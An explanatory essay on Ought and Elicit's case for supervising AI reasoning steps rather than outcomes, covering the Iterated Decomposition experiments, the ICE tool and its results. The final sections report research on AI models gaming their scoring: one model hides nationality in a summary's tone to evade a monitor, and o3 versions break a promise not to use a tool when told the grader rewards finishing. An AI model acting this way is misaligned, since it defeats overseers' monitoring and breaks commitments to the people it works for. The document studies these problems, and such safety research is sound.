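Ought wanted Elicit to do more than save researchers time. In April 2022, four months before Appleton started, its founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* why they preferred to judge AI systems by their reasoning steps.

### Why supervise the process?

Some results arrive too late for anyone to learn from them. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects until the thirty years are up, but a company can measure within minutes whether a video kept someone watching. Ought therefore worried that training on outcomes would make AI much better at persuading people and holding their attention than at policy, planning or research. Good reasoning can make up for missing results. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes unfold in space, but they expected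 the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

The founders' other argument was about safety. Any score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a system trained to get high scores may eventually tamper with the scoring if that is easier than doing the job. If people understand what each part does and have good reason to expect it to do that well, they don't need a final score that the system could game. Ought called this "safety by construction", which seems too strong, because a bad step can also fool the person judging it. The founders said the essay contained almost no new ideas and credited any new ones mostly to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

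Their main example was someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. That person might:

1. Work out what they want to know, including which kind of iron, what benefit they hope for and how they will decide.
2. Search for papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is low enough.
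4. Throw out every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarise what is left in a way that explains the evidence.
6. If nothing is left, loosen the question and search again.

Appleton's magnesium example, from a year later, has much the same outline, so her talk applied an existing Ought idea to interface design. Ought's version was stricter about evidence, since it rejected studies with a high risk of bias, while Appleton's filter used criteria such as citations. She also divided the work between models and ordinary software, and showed designers what people could inspect between steps.

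Ought also allowed for a system to choose its own steps, because it saw splitting up a task as just another task. Elicit's later Research Agent therefore departed more from Appleton's advice than from Ought's original plan.

### Finding the step that fails

Ought tested its approach on Elicit in the January 2023 paper *Iterated Decomposition*. Reppert and colleagues describe a method much like debugging. A developer splits a task into a few steps, runs them on papers for which the right answers are known, and looks for the step that went wrong. The developer then improves that step, perhaps by splitting it further or rewriting its prompt, and tests the full sequence again.

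To find the bad step, the team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool for developers. ICE records the input and output of each step of a Python program, even when the program makes thousands of model calls. Developers can browse the steps as a tree, sort them in a table, or open one to read its exact prompt, with the parts the program filled in highlighted in colour.

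The team started from the method Elicit was already using, which ranked a paper's paragraphs and answered from the top one. Accuracy rose on every task, measured on a separate set of test cases:

| Task | Cases | Elicit's method | Best refined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
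| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these samples are small. The improvement in placebo descriptions, for instance, is a rise from 5 correct answers to 13.

For the placebo question, the researchers tried to copy how they read a trial themselves. One set of steps had the model list the groups in the trial, describe each one, and judge whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Another had the model judge from each paragraph in turn whether the trial had used a placebo, then combined the answers.

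Checking each paragraph produced nearly all of the improvement, and the steps modelled on trial groups contributed almost nothing. Whenever these steps identified a likely placebo group, they also indicated that participants might have known which group they were in, so the result was "unclear". This was the model's output even for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in which the placebo came in an identically labelled bottle. ICE was useful here because the final score alone would have suggested that the more human-like steps helped.

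Ought's simple keyword search was only two trials behind the refined method on this question. But it scored only 10% on describing the placebo, so the extra model calls helped much more with that harder task.

### Missed information

When Elicit reported how well participants had kept to their treatment, 51 of its 64 errors were missed information and only 4 were hallucinations. All 51 began with the ranking step, which had chosen a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. When the researchers supplied the right passages by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%.

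They fixed this by using the language model to pick the paragraphs. For each paragraph, the software calculated the probability the model assigned to a reply that the excerpt didn't mention the answer. This score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, or pieces of words. A lower score indicated a more relevant paragraph. This found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%, partly because the old method never chose more than one. Accuracy on the task rose to 61%.

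Worked examples from experts raised it to 70%. For one study, the model's answer without the examples was that both groups had shown good compliance, and the examples led it to add that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal. Missed-information errors fell from 51 to 18 and hallucinations disappeared, but cases where the output included something the paper didn't contain doubled from 6 to 12.

Adding steps didn't always help. Accuracy on this task fell from 61% to 54% when the team added one to weed out unnecessary paragraphs. The combination that worked best on medical trials also worked best on the language-processing papers, where the team used examples from that field instead. This is some evidence that the method wasn't just tuned to medical trials.

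The results are better evidence for finding and fixing the weak step than for copying human reasoning. Much of the gain came from better paragraph selection and worked examples, which a developer could use without believing in factored cognition.

The comparison most relevant to Ought's theory is also out of date. The final placebo method did much better than pasting the paper into a single prompt, but the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time (about 3,000 words, including its answer), so a long paper didn't fit. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their steps helped mostly by helping the model make better use of long texts. Current models can take a whole paper in one prompt, so the method's advantage in accuracy is probably smaller now.

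Appleton was one of the paper's seven authors, and her listed contribution is that she "created figures". Luke Stebbing implemented ICE's features, Stuhlmüller ran the placebo study, and Justin Reppert and Charlie George ran the other studies. The paper shows the kind of work going on around Appleton, but it gives no reason to credit her with the experiments or ICE. Making the figures was still a natural job for her, as she had spent years illustrating programming concepts. One figure contrasts a black-box model with a chain of readable steps.

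### Developers and users

An appendix to the paper classifies supervision by its purpose, by who does it, and by whether that person knows the right answer. By these criteria, Ought's developers and Elicit's users were doing quite different jobs:

| | Developer using ICE | Researcher using Elicit |
|---|---|---|
| What they saw | Every prompt and intermediate result | The answer and the passage behind it |
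| Right answer | Known in advance | Usually unknown |
| Main purpose | Improving the steps | Deciding whether to trust the answer |

Users were still supervising in the paper's sense, which is checking individual steps. Reppert and colleagues list the user as a possible supervisor and count deciding whether to trust an answer as one purpose of supervision. Elicit's method at the time had two main steps, and users saw output from both. The quoted passage came from the ranking step and the answer from the next.

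But users could check the second step much better than the first, because they couldn't see the paragraphs the ranking model hadn't selected. A user could open the paper and look for a better passage, but that meant redoing the step rather than supervising it.

Developers could also do more than users about a mistake. Fixing a bad step could improve every later answer, while a user who spotted a wrong dose might correct only one cell. Source checking was therefore a limited form of process supervision, which helped people judge individual answers much more than it helped them judge how Elicit reasoned.

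The design was related to Ought's early research. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, the founders described experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which people stood in for AI systems. One person read a whole text, and a second person, who had read less of it, had to evaluate the first person's work. Elicit's users were in the second person's position whenever they checked an answer about a paper they hadn't read.

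The founders also described ways of giving users more control. Elicit flagged answers that a model was unsure about, sometimes using a second model to estimate the uncertainty, so that users knew which to check first. The founders hoped Notebooks would let a researcher try an analysis on a few papers, correct it, and then run it on 10,000. Users would then have been in much the same position as Ought's developers, although they would still have had to work out the right answers for the first few papers themselves.

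Elicit hoped the product would influence other companies too. In October 2023 Elicit said it was "built using process supervision" and wanted to show users that they could demand transparency and control from AI products. An easy-to-use interface was important to that plan because few researchers would open a tool like ICE. But Elicit offered no evidence that its users had started demanding this of other companies.

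### Would process supervision survive competition?

Ought conceded the main practical objection in its original essay. "You could almost always do better through end-to-end training," the founders wrote, at least on any single measure. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final result, so the parts no longer have separate jobs that people can understand. Computer vision and language processing had both begun with more structured systems, which end-to-end training had replaced.

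The founders hoped that one part of an advanced process-based system could protect it by reviewing proposed changes and rejecting any that made another part's role unclear, even if overall results improved. In the comments on Ought's Alignment Forum version of the essay, a reader asked why developers under strong pressure to improve results would build in such a rule. The reader thought cost savings offered more hope. A company making a robot arm, for example, might combine general vision and movement networks because the cost of training each could be spread across many products. Another commenter replied that developers had their own reason to care about the process, since a system trained only on outcomes might misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

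Both replies are plausible, but neither guarantees that the parts will stay understandable. Companies that make literature review tools also have a commercial reason to show how the tool reaches its results, because their customers have to defend their methods. That reason is weaker for products whose users only want a quick answer.

### What happens inside a step?

A readable series of steps can also give a false impression of how a model reached its answer, because the model may write out its reasoning and then answer for some other reason. Reppert and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested splitting the task into separate calls to the model. If one call produces the reasoning and the next has only that reasoning to work from, the reasoning must have played a part in the answer.

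Elicit's method came fairly close to Ought's aim, because the answering model saw only one paragraph of the paper. But if the trial was well known, the model could also have drawn on what it remembered from training, and a quotation doesn't show how the model interpreted the paragraph.

Ought responded by limiting each model call to a small task. A model answering a narrow question about one paragraph has little room for elaborate hidden reasoning. But larger steps can do more useful work, so developers will be tempted to put more into each call as models improve.

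### Later evidence

Elicit, the founders' company, still held Ought's view after Appleton left. Its post *Against RL*, published in January 2025, criticises reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The post calls this fast, intuitive "System 1" learning and argues for slower "System 2" learning, in which a system works out what it should conclude from each piece of evidence. For example, when a new feature fails, a product team can learn a lot from that one case by investigating whether the idea, the design or the software was at fault. The post predicts many more successes for reinforcement learning, but warns that it wastes data, makes reasoning harder to read and encourages reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want). It doesn't offer a working alternative.

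A Google DeepMind experiment shows why checking the steps may not be enough. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan using only its own summary. They set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing.

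MONA prevented this with the same checks on each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The summary step was therefore not rewarded for helping the decision step cheat. This supports Ought's more demanding position, that final results shouldn't shape the individual steps. But Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it can stop a model from finding good strategies that people don't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step.

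By 2026, more direct evidence supported Ought's worry about gaming. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the model's grader (the system scoring its work) rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders wanted. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish a job. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend was weaker in some of the coding tests, but overall, later versions were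 more likely to do what the documents said the grader rewarded.

This doesn't show that process supervision would solve the problem, because a model can also learn to please whoever judges its steps. The problem affects Elicit too, since it uses other companies' models for many of its steps. In December 2025, for example, Elicit rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 above rival models for extracting data and writing reports. Elicit can decide what each call receives and check what it returns, but it can't control how the other company trained the model.
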